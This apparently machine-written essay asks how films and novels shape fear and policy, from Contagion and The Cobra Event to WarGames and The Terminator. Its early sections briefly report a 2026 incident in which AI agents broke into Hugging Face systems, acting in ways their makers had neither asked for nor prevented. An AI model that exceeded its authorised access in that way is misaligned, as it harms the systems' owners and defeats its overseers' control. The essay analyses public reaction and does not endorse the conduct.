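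A survey already under way when the news broke would be more useful. Researchers could compare people who answered on 20 and 21 July with people who answered on 23 and 24 July, before much else had changed. With 1,000 people in each group and about half of them worried, chance could produce a difference of about four percentage points, so researchers could detect only a larger change. A jump in rentals of *The Terminator* that week would be the closest equivalent of the *Contagion* charts, but it would show that people were curious, not that they took AI risk more seriously.

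### Reading about machines that talk to each other

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* tested whether news of a real technology can raise fears familiar from science fiction. Researchers recruited 170 Americans shortly after Moltbook appeared, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other without direct human involvement. Half the participants, chosen at random, read a short article about such networks, while the rest read about uses of AI that serve people. All participants then rated how much AI threatens humanity's existence and how anxious they felt about it.

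Those who had read about the networks saw AI as a greater existential threat and were more anxious. Most of the difference came from people who used AI tools heavily. This is surprising if people fear AI mainly because they know it only from films. Perhaps heavy users found it easier to imagine thousands of chatbots talking to each other because they know what a chatbot is like.

The experiment supports the idea that events matter, because the participants read about something that existed and watched no film. But the preprint has limitations. The comparison article described helpful AI, so it may have calmed its readers, and some of the difference could come from that. The groups were also small. With about 85 people in each, the smallest difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is

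(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 85) ≈ 0.43

standard deviations, which is fairly large for one short article. A comparison between heavy and light users splits the groups again and is less certain still. Nor did anyone check whether the readers thought of science fiction at all.

### How the two cases differ

| | *Contagion* in 2020 | Skynet in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When people turned to the film | While the virus was still spreading | After the break-in was over |
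| Who experienced the harm | Almost everyone, through illness or restrictions | Hugging Face; most people only read about it |
| What matched | A new virus, social distancing, false cures, the wait for a vaccine | AI acted in a way its makers had not intended |
| What did not match | The film's virus was far deadlier, and order broke down more | No nuclear weapons, no sudden awakening, no deaths |

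Both films were already old when the events occurred, but people used them differently. Viewers of *Contagion* wanted to know what would happen to them next, and the film gave some usable answers. In *Terminator 2*, the next event is a nuclear war, which offers viewers less practical guidance. Someone asked Burns about flying to Hong Kong, but it seems unlikely that anyone would ask James Cameron for similar advice about securing a server.

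People in lockdown could also compare *Contagion* with their own lives, as Annarita did with the masks. Hardly anyone could do this with the July attack, so readers had to rely on journalists for the comparison with a film. People who use AI agents every day may be an exception, which would fit the result of the experiment on AI social networks.

A close match can also be partly luck, because people choose the film after the event. In March 2020, Stolworthy reports, they were also pointing to a Dean Koontz thriller, *The Simpsons* and an old clip from the British comedy *Yes Minister*. Suppose there are 200 outbreak stories and each has a 1% chance of closely matching the next pandemic by accident. The chance that at least one does is

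1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

so a match that people discover afterwards proves little about the writer's foresight. *Contagion* deserves more credit than this, because its makers had expert advice. The July attack had no such obvious counterpart. Journalists compared it to at least five films, most of which have little in common beyond a creature or machine that does something unexpected.

Comparing a real event to a worse fictional one might even make it seem less serious. Alessia felt better after *Contagion* because the real pandemic was milder than the one in the film. Similarly, someone who hears about "Skynet Day" and then learns that nobody died may be relieved, even though the agents did something their makers had neither asked for nor prevented. Researchers could test this by describing the break-in to two groups, using the name Skynet with only one, and asking both how likely an AI takeover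 is.

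## Politicians who cited fiction

Unlike most readers, a president who finds a story believable can change the budget in response. In the winter of 1997–98 Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's thriller about an engineered virus. By the following summer he had asked Congress for about $300 million to defend against biological and chemical terrorism. The dates show only that he made the request after reading the novel, though some writers have concluded that the novel changed American policy.

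### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

The fullest account is in *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006) by Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan. She used government documents, memoirs and interviews with nine people who had helped make the policy. In late December 1997, Clinton attended a private gathering of leading Democrats and other prominent people at Hilton Head, South Carolina, where he asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could use the new genetics to make viruses more harmful. Venter said it was possible and urged him to read Preston's novel, which had come out that autumn.

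The novel scared Clinton. He pressed it on friends and officials, including Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, according to Crowley, who reviewed *Germs*, a 2001 book by three *New York Times* reporters. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, retells another episode from *Germs*. After a White House meeting on a different subject, Clinton took John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, into the Oval Office and asked whether the novel's plot could really happen. In Wright's account, Hamre answered that it was "theoretically plausible".

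In March 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, held a secret exercise for about forty senior officials, including members of the Cabinet. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had told him to frighten them so that they would want to act. A genetic engineer made up a virus for the exercise. As it spread through California and the Southwest in the scenario, Clarke demanded to know what each department would do. It became clear that the government had little idea, and nobody asked whether terrorists could make such a virus.

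Clinton met seven outside experts on 10 April, with much of his Cabinet listening. His press secretary told reporters that Clinton had wanted a thorough briefing, according to USIS Washington File's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998). Clinton asked whether fears like those in the novel were plausible, and the experts assured him they were. The experts later proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million on a national stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines.

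The funding came more slowly. Clinton's June 1998 request included $51 million for the stockpile, and TIME reports that he had signed roughly that amount into law by 21 October. In January 1999 he announced that he would ask for nearly $1.4 billion for defence against chemical and biological terrorism, more than double the figure from two years earlier.

That month, in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad of the New York Times*, Clinton (1999) also gave reasons for his interest. He first listed terrorist attacks, the old Soviet weapons programmes and computer hackers. Then he brought up novels about the future and said that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong", though he allowed that such writers sometimes are. He had found Preston's account of his sources fairly credible. He had also read a book about terrorists who shut down the telephone network, but he couldn't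 remember its title.

The next day, in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*, Clinton (1999) joked about it. He thanked the biologist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, for bringing him experts to cite, because then "nobody thought I was just reading too many novels late at night". He evidently expected people to laugh at a president who got his worries from a thriller, even one about disease. Later in the speech he warned the public against believing that everything in a novel or an exciting film would happen within a day.

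### What Washington was doing before he read it

TIME quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote that Clinton held the April meeting "as a result of having read" the novel. According to a 2001 review in the Texas Observer, *Germs* claims that the novel did more than military prodding to spark Clinton's interest in biological defence.

Clinton claimed a much longer interest. He told the two reporters that Berger had teased him, saying nobody around him had given the subject any thought when he began talking about it six years earlier. That goes back to the start of his presidency, almost five years before the novel came out. He may have remembered this in his own favor, and he admitted that the subject had mostly come up as part of terrorism in general. However, the White House had already described his interest as "longstanding" when it announced the April meeting, four months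 before the *New York Times* reported that the novel had influenced him. His conversation with Venter also counts against the claim that the novel started his interest. If Clinton's memoir is right, he asked about engineered viruses first, and Venter recommended the novel in reply.

Others in Washington had been working on the problem since at least 1995. That March, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed twelve people. The cult had also tried to use anthrax. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar held hearings on the attack in 1995 and 1996. Their staff concluded that terrorism with such weapons was "no longer the stuff of science fiction or adventure movies", more than a year before Preston's novel appeared.

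Wright describes what followed, all of it before Clinton began reading the book. In April 1996 Clinton signed a law that tightened control over dangerous microbes. Later that year Congress approved $42.6 million to train and equip people to respond to an attack. In August 1997 Lederberg brought out a special issue on biological weapons for the American Medical Association's journal, and in October a Pentagon panel recommended another $1 billion for chemical and biological defence.

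The 1998 plans did go further, adding civilian medical research and a stockpile for the general public. But Lederberg had been calling for a large civilian research programme since 1995, so Clinton did not need Preston for the idea. Lederberg had lacked money. An aide to Nunn recalled that in 1996 "we could hardly get a dime" for preparedness at home. By May 1998, some officials told the *Washington Post* they were surprised at how fast the president was moving. If the novel made an already interested president impatient, that would explain the change of pace, but so would Clarke's exercise or the many alarming television broadcasts that winter. In one, for instance, the secretary of defense held up a bag of sugar and claimed that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington.

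The novel's influence is also hard to separate from that of the officials, because some of them had helped to write it. Richard Danzig, a defence official, helped Preston get access to people in the government and made literary suggestions. Bill Patrick, who had once developed biological weapons for the US Army, quietly advised him. So did Frank Young, who had been responsible for medical preparations at the Public Health Service. These men already thought the danger was urgent, and their view reached the president through Preston's novel, which kept him up at night.

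Clinton checked the story in Preston's novel with seven experts, including Lederberg, Young and Venter, who had helped choose the group. Young had advised Preston, and Venter had told Clinton to read the book. *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), a caption at the National Library of Medicine, lists Young as moderator. Clinton may have felt that a novelist and two scientists had reached the same conclusion independently, when all three had partly been listening to one another.

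### The charge of science-fiction policy

MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) argues that President Clinton should not have been alarmed by Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*. C. J. Peters of the CDC, a leading expert on viruses like the one in the novel, told the magazine there was "no way in hell" that Preston's virus would work. The molecular biologist Norton Zinder said that the people promoting the threat were "making a living out of scaring people". Aum Shinrikyo had tried at least nine biological attacks, and all had failed.

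The article's larger complaint is that the money should have gone to better vaccines for common diseases. Peters cautiously guessed that Ebola, Lassa and similar viruses killed about 6,000 people a year worldwide. Tuberculosis killed three million in 1997, and malaria perhaps 2.7 million.

Peters's objection applies to the virus more than to the policy. A stockpile of anthrax drugs or smallpox vaccine is useful whether or not anyone could build the virus in the novel, and the article calls anthrax and smallpox legitimate concerns. The point about priorities is harder to answer. Suppose an attack that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening in any year. It would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year, one for every 300 from tuberculosis. If spending $300 million a year prevented a tenth of those deaths, each life saved would cost $300,000. Many American safety rules cost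 much more per life saved, but treating a tuberculosis patient in a poor country costs far less.

The 1% figure is invented, and the dispute was about how to choose such a number. Wright found that those who pushed for more money asked what a terrorist could conceivably do, while the doubters asked what terrorists had actually done. One survey of the twentieth century examined 269 claims about the use of biological agents and found only five cases in which terrorists had used them or tried to. Only one of the five, a cult's poisoning of salad bars in Oregon, harmed anyone, and nobody died. Paul Pillar, then deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, thought that the focus on exotic weapons took money and attention away from more likely attacks.

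A story helps the first group much more than the doubters, because a novelist can show one terrible attack but not all the years in which nothing happens. The doubters' method also has a weakness, since Aum Shinrikyo's nine failures are reassuring only if the next group is no more capable.

Clinton answered the complaint about common diseases by saying that the new vaccines and laboratories would also help against natural infections, even if nobody ever attacked. Wright doubts this, because much of the research that the advisers proposed concerned agents developed as weapons rather than ordinary causes of illness. Clinton also told the reporters that he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if critics could say in twenty years that he had exaggerated. But twenty years without an attack could mean either that the spending had worked or that it had never been needed.

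In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at one of the Army's biodefence laboratories. In 2020 the stockpile became important in a natural pandemic, and the government ordered 500 million respirator masks for it. The government had funded the stockpile partly because officials worried about an attacker, a worry that Preston's *The Cobra Event* had sharpened.

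### A senator and *The Hot Zone*

On 2 June 1998, while Clinton was preparing his request, Senator Lauch Faircloth of North Carolina opened a hearing on epidemics and bioterrorism. "I am not a scientist but I am a pretty good reader," he said, according to the U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations transcript, *Preparedness for Epidemics and Bioterrorism* (1998). He had recently read *The Hot Zone*, also by Preston, and it had made him think about how hard it is to protect people from viruses.

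*The Hot Zone* is a nonfiction account of a 1989 outbreak of a form of Ebola among monkeys at a facility in Reston, Virginia. MIT Technology Review complains that Preston builds up to a catastrophe that never came. People had been exposed to the virus for up to six weeks before the authorities noticed, and although four animal handlers showed signs of infection, none fell ill. A true story can therefore leave readers with much the same picture as a thriller, and they have less reason to doubt it.

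Faircloth soon turned to other evidence, saying that fewer than 40% of local health departments could connect online to the CDC or their state health department, and that about a fifth still used rotary telephones. His first witness, the fire chief of Charlotte, described a man who had walked into the county courthouse that February with a bomb that he claimed contained a dangerous chemical. Technicians took 17 hours to establish that it didn't and to blow it up. Only one paragraph of Faircloth's speech depended on *The Hot Zone*, and he could have made the rest without it. He was also only standing in for the subcommittee's chairman, Arlen Specter, who was in hospital after a heart operation.

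Preston himself had testified that spring at the invitation of the Senate's intelligence committee, which was holding its own hearings on chemical and biological threats. The other witnesses included specialists in biological weapons and an executive from the defence company Lockheed. TIME notes that Donna Shalala, the health secretary, began a February 1999 article about the administration's plans with *The Cobra Event*. By then the policy was in place, and the novel was a convenient way to introduce it.

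### Reagan, Hancock and Biden

Ronald Reagan's case resembles Clinton's. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager connects his home computer to a military one and starts what he thinks is a game, and the military computer nearly launches a real nuclear attack. Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. According to *Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into the military's computers. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

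The screenwriters had also consulted an expert, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned about the same weakness in 1967. His warning first reached a president sixteen years later, through the film. This is a stronger case than Clinton's because Reagan's own question prompted the review. But the directive came fifteen months after the film, and many officials worked on it during that time.

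Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary from before the COVID-19 pandemic until June 2021, said in a radio interview in February 2021 that *Contagion* had influenced his vaccine planning. In the film, people fight over the vaccine once it exists. Hancock said he had therefore expected the worst pressure to come after scientists developed a vaccine, and had wanted to order enough doses for everyone in the country and settle early who would get them first. He did not claim that the film was his main source of advice. Governments whose ministers never mentioned *Contagion* also bought large quantities of vaccine in advance, so the film may have changed how hard he pushed more than what he decided. The lesson was still sound, and he could not easily have learned it from a graph of infections.

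On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, an AI called the Entity deceives a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. But the White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened, so Reed's anecdote is weak evidence that the film influenced Biden's policy.

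### *The Terminator* in Washington

American officials have cited *The Terminator* for years as a warning, but they disagree about what it warns of. Reynolds (2023) collects examples from the Pentagon. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" when asking how people could know what was going on in the mind of a machine that could kill. The same year Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines make decisions faster than people can, even if the decisions are bad.

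Selva's worry is a reason to slow down, but Work's version gives the military a reason to hurry, because facing such machines without having any would be worse. Reynolds objects that this kind of talk may set off a panic about rivals and suggest that faster development is the way to be safe. Both Selva and Work used the Terminator to describe a weapon that some government had chosen to build, rather than an AI takeover.

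Others bring up robots to dismiss them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a degree in artificial intelligence, complained to the *New York Times* in 2023 about how often he had to tell colleagues that the main dangers of AI would not come from evil robots with red lasers for eyes. He was right to correct them, but the argument for AI takeover doesn't involve such robots, and a colleague who heard only this correction might think Obernolte had also answered concerns about loss of control.

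David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that the future to fear was that of George Orwell's *1984*, in which a government watches its citizens and rewrites the past, and not that of *The Terminator*. The difference matters because a person who fears censorship will want different laws from one who fears losing control of a machine. But the novel is no better as evidence than the film. Governments have spied on people and falsified records many times, and Sacks could have relied on those cases without citing either story.

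Some officials have struggled with people dismissing real systems as fiction. John Shanahan, an Air Force general who worked on military AI, told Congress that nobody would believe in the technology until they had seen it work, and that people had to accept it was "real and not just science fiction". Ronald Reagan's opponents exploited this reaction in the 1980s by naming his plan for a missile shield after *Star Wars*. The plan had serious technical problems, including some in its software, but the nickname made it easy for people to laugh at the plan before they had heard about any of those problems.

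Campaigners against autonomous weapons have to decide whether the films are worth that risk. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events, because scholars often assert that popular culture influences world politics but rarely investigate how. She was interested in a slower kind of influence than a president reading a thriller. On this view, stories help determine what people think a new weapon is, and so which rules for it seem sensible. Films can influence a campaign in this way even if no film caused anyone to join it.

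The campaigners did use fiction openly. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published one article in 2014 on how the film *RoboCop* "hits the right messages" and another on science fiction becoming reality. Reynolds likewise cites research in which science fiction gave advocacy groups narratives. Interviews can show how campaigners think about such references, but not whether the public responds to them. Carpenter's later survey with Kevin Young found that the phrase "killer robots" had no measurable effect on Americans as a whole.

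### Starting, speeding and decorating

A story could prompt a policy, speed up one that was already coming, or have no effect on policy beyond being mentioned in a speech. To show that a story prompted a policy, a historian would want to find a politician who had ignored the subject before, acted soon after reading or watching the story, and was not being pressed by anyone else to act.

| Politician and story | Already under way | What followed | Likely role of the story |
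|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, *WarGames* | Expert warnings since 1967 | A review, then a directive in 1984 | Started the review |
| Clinton, *The Cobra Event* | Hearings, a law and funding from 1995 to 1997 | A stockpile and a larger research budget | Sped up the policy |
| Faircloth, *The Hot Zone* | A hearing on a known problem | Testimony about health departments | Decoration |
| Hancock, *Contagion* | A worldwide race for vaccines | Early orders and a priority list | Perhaps sped up a decision |
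| Biden, *Dead Reckoning* | Talks with AI companies | An executive order | Mostly decoration |

Even Reagan's case doesn't fully meet the test, because the specialists already had their answer when he asked. In both his case and Clinton's, experts talked to writers, the writers reached a president, and the president went back to the experts. The story got a warning past the staff who usually stand between a specialist and the president. A story can do this just as well for a bad warning as for a good one, so it matters whom the president asks next.

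The table also leaves out politicians who saw a film and did nothing. If 200 senior politicians watched *Contagion* and one of them ordered more vaccine because of it, historians would hear about that one. Politicians and their aides also choose which stories to tell about themselves, and a president alarmed by a thriller makes a better story than one alarmed by a Pentagon panel. Liptak hopes that *Biological War: A Scenario*, in which the journalist Annie Jacobsen imagines an engineered plague escaping from a Russian laboratory, will reach the right people as Preston's novel did, though that has rarely happened.

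Outbreak stories seem to have led to more definite action than *The Terminator* has. Part of the reason may be that a minister frightened by an outbreak story can buy something in response. In 1998 and 2020, health agencies already had lists of drugs and vaccines they wanted. Nobody could have given Selva a similar list for his conundrum. Real events also helped, since Clinton could point to the Tokyo attack and Hancock was in the middle of a pandemic.

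*WarGames* complicates the comparison because Reagan took the film seriously, and it is about a computer that nearly destroys the world. But he asked about the boy who broke into the computer, and his directive dealt with people who might get into government computers. It did not address the film's other problem, a machine that controls the missiles and can't distinguish a real war from a game.
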